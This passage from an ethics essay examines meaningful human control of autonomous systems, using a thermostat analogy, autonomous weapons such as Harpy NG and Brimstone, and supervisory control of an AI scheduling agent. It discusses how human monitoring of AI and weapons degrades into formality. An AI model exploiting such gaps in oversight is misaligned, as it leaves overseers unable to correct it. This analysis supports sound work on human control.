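One could also have the opposite worry, that an ideal machine could meet the tracking condition without any human taking part in its decisions. This would be possible if the condition only requires the machine to respond as human moral reasons demand. Keeping a human responsible would then depend entirely on the tracing condition.

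### Changing the reason and leaving the dial alone

The equation for the thermostat suggests a test. The tester changes the reason without changing the encoded value, then checks whether anything in the whole system of people and machines responds. Anyone in the system may turn the dial, but the tester may not.

For the family, the tester would ask what happens when the daughter needs 23 degrees and the thermostat is still set to 20. The answer depends on the arrangement:

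| Arrangement | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat alone | The room stays at 20 | Fails |
| A parent who checks on the child | The parent turns the dial to 23 | Passes |
| A babysitter with orders not to touch the heating | The babysitter notices but does nothing | Fails |
| A device that sets 23 if the child has a temperature | The room warms to 23 | Passes |

Like the agoraphobic, the babysitter recognises the reason but can't act on it. In her case, the arrangement prevents her.

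The device in the last row passes without a human, but only because somebody predicted this reason and encoded it. Suppose that next month the child has a different illness and needs a cooler room. The device would heat the room anyway, while an attentive parent would turn the dial down. Passing once therefore shows only that the device responds to one change. To find out how far its responsiveness extends, the tester has to try reasons the designers didn't encode.

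The tester also has to check that the system does not respond to irrelevant changes, because a family that turns the dial up and down all night might reach 23 degrees by luck. The tester could change the colour of the child's pyjamas and see whether the temperature stays the same.

The tester must first decide who belongs to the system and how long they have to respond. Almost any thermostat would pass if we waited long enough, because somebody would eventually come home and notice the child. A half-hour delay may be fine for a chilly bedroom but would be too long for a missile. As in any test of tracking, the tester must also know the right response, which here means knowing that the illness is a reason to heat the room.

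Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tell a story about the Falklands War that has the same structure. The British navy's Goalkeeper, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles, supposedly classified an incoming Exocet as friendly because it was French-made, although Argentina had fired it. The story can't be right as told, since the Royal Navy only fitted Goalkeeper to its ships after the war. It is still a good illustration, because the encoded value is a type of missile that allies use, and the reason to spare that type disappears when an enemy starts firing it.

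### People who turn the dial

Supporters of the reasons account can reply that the objection is based on too small a system, since the tracking condition applies to people and technology together. For example, a thermostat and an attentive parent can together respond to a sick child, even though the thermostat can't do so alone.

This reply shows that the reasons account is not loop-based control under another name. The attentive parent and the babysitter may both be on the loop, with the same view of the child and the same distance to the dial. The test distinguishes them even though their positions are the same, because it depends on whether the people in the system can recognise a new reason and act on it in time.

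However, even with this reply, much of the objection still holds. The machine still only reduces an error, and a person has to respond to any reason that nobody encoded, so if she is asleep, the child stays cold. Designers therefore can't claim that a system tracks human reasons just because a person could in principle change its settings.

The Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon, is a much more serious case. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, it can fly over an area for up to nine hours searching for enemy radar, and it attacks without further human intervention. They warn that an enemy may quickly move a radar from an uninhabited place to somewhere near a school or hospital. The weapon would still be looking for a radar signal, but there would now be a strong reason not to attack. If nobody is watching and able to intervene, the system fails the test, however carefully the commander chose the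 area.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use this kind of case against the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which, like Roorda's, relies on the control commanders exercise when they plan an attack. They think the approach may work for targets that planners can map in advance, but is much less useful for targets that appear during the mission.

Whether a system responds to reasons also depends on the length of time considered. The original version of the British Brimstone missile searches for targets inside a box that a human has chosen. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let a human select the target with a laser. The system of people and missiles responded to a reason over the whole period, but it could not have done so during the flight of one of the original missiles.

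Calvert describes similar differences in speed for automated cars. Designers, regulators and society can change a car's behaviour by updating it remotely, while drivers can improve their control through experience and training. Such updates might prevent future accidents, but they are too slow to protect a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

### A loop at a higher level

Baum and colleagues accept that their method involves a loop. They describe running an AI agent as "a supervisory-control loop in its own right". The idea of supervisory control comes from Thomas Sheridan, who studied what people do when they stop operating a process and start supervising a machine that operates it. He gave the supervisor five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring what happens, intervening when necessary, and learning for next time.

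Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because people's attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Watching every message would also defeat the purpose of having an AI secretary. So Baum and colleagues shift most of the research leader's work to planning, teaching and learning, and place the loop at the level of distal reasons.

But moving to a higher level still leaves us with loop-based control. Engineers often put one controller inside another, an arrangement called cascade control. In some heating systems, a room controller sets the target temperature for the boiler's water, and the boiler's own controller keeps the water at that temperature. The room's target of 20 degrees is more distal than the water's target of 55 degrees, but it is still a reference value. Likewise, the research leader's rule that every student gets a meeting within two weeks is more distal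 than a reason to accept one request, and software could enforce it without anyone thinking about the students.

What the leader checks when she inspects the agent's work matters more. If she only checks whether the agent followed her normative agenda, she is measuring r − y. If she asks whether the agenda still fits her reasons for writing it, she is looking for n − r, the part of the shortfall the thermostat couldn't detect.

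For example, suppose the agent offers a student a meeting in eight days. This is well within the limit, so the log contains no violations. But the student will lose his place at the university unless he sees the leader this week. A leader who only looks for violations will find nothing wrong. One who also talks to her students may learn about the problem, see him tomorrow and add an exception to the agenda. The agent, the agenda and the log are the same in both cases, but only the second arrangement passes the test.

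Baum and colleagues require the second kind of inspection because they want the leader to revise the agenda in light of what she finds, so she does more than set a target. It is less clear how a logician could state this requirement formally. To include n − r in a proof, the logician would have to write down n, which would then be another reference value that might be wrong.

A logician could still prove useful properties of the rest of the arrangement, for example that a revised agenda takes effect before the agent handles its next message, that every refusal appears in the log, and that the agent cannot change either document itself. These properties ensure that the leader's corrections reach the machine, but not that the leader will notice when a correction is needed.

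### Rules for how much control a weapon needs

Amoroso and Tamburrini use loops even more explicitly. They reject a single level of human control for all weapons, because the same rule would be too lax for a weapon that searches for targets over a city and too strict for one that shoots down incoming shells. Their if-then rules therefore assign one of five levels, depending on the mission, the place and the weapon. The table summarises when they would allow each level.

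| What the human does | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|
| Selects the targets and starts every attack | By default |
| Chooses among targets that a program suggests | By default |
| Approves targets that a program selects | By exception, for example if planners chose the targets beforehand or there are no civilians in the area |
| Supervises the program and can abort an attack | By exception, only for defence against objects such as missiles |
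| Sets the mission goals and then leaves the weapon alone | Not acceptable, unless tight limits on space and time make the choice of targets traceable to a human |

States would have to agree on the exceptions internationally. Amoroso and Tamburrini want every rule to preserve three human roles. Humans have to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, be criminally liable if an attack breaks the law, and make the decisions about other people's lives as moral agents.

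Formal tracking is loop-based control, since its rules specify where a human must be in the loop. But the reasons for and against an attack don't have to become reference values. If a human must approve each target, she can refuse because a hospital is nearby, even if nobody wrote a rule about hospitals.

The default also makes omissions less dangerous. A thermostat with no instructions for a sick child stays at 20 degrees. If states have not agreed on an exception for some mission, a human has to choose the targets, so the machine does not act on its own in cases the list omits. A mistaken exception is more dangerous. States might allow weaker control on the high seas because civilians are rarely there, and then a boat full of refugees might sail into the area.

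Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise that a human's position in the loop can become a formality. As weapons get faster, a supervisor may have time only to watch. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers ten kilometres in about 33 seconds, and several may arrive together. People also tend to trust machines too much, especially when their only role is to override decisions a machine has already made. The proposal therefore requires training, and systems that give operators information and reasons they can understand.

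These measures improve an officer's chances of noticing a reason to hold fire, but she might still approve whatever the program selects. A tester could check for this in an exercise by placing a lifeboat among the targets on her screen. If she approves it with the others, she has followed the rule, but neither she nor the weapon has responded to the people in the boat.
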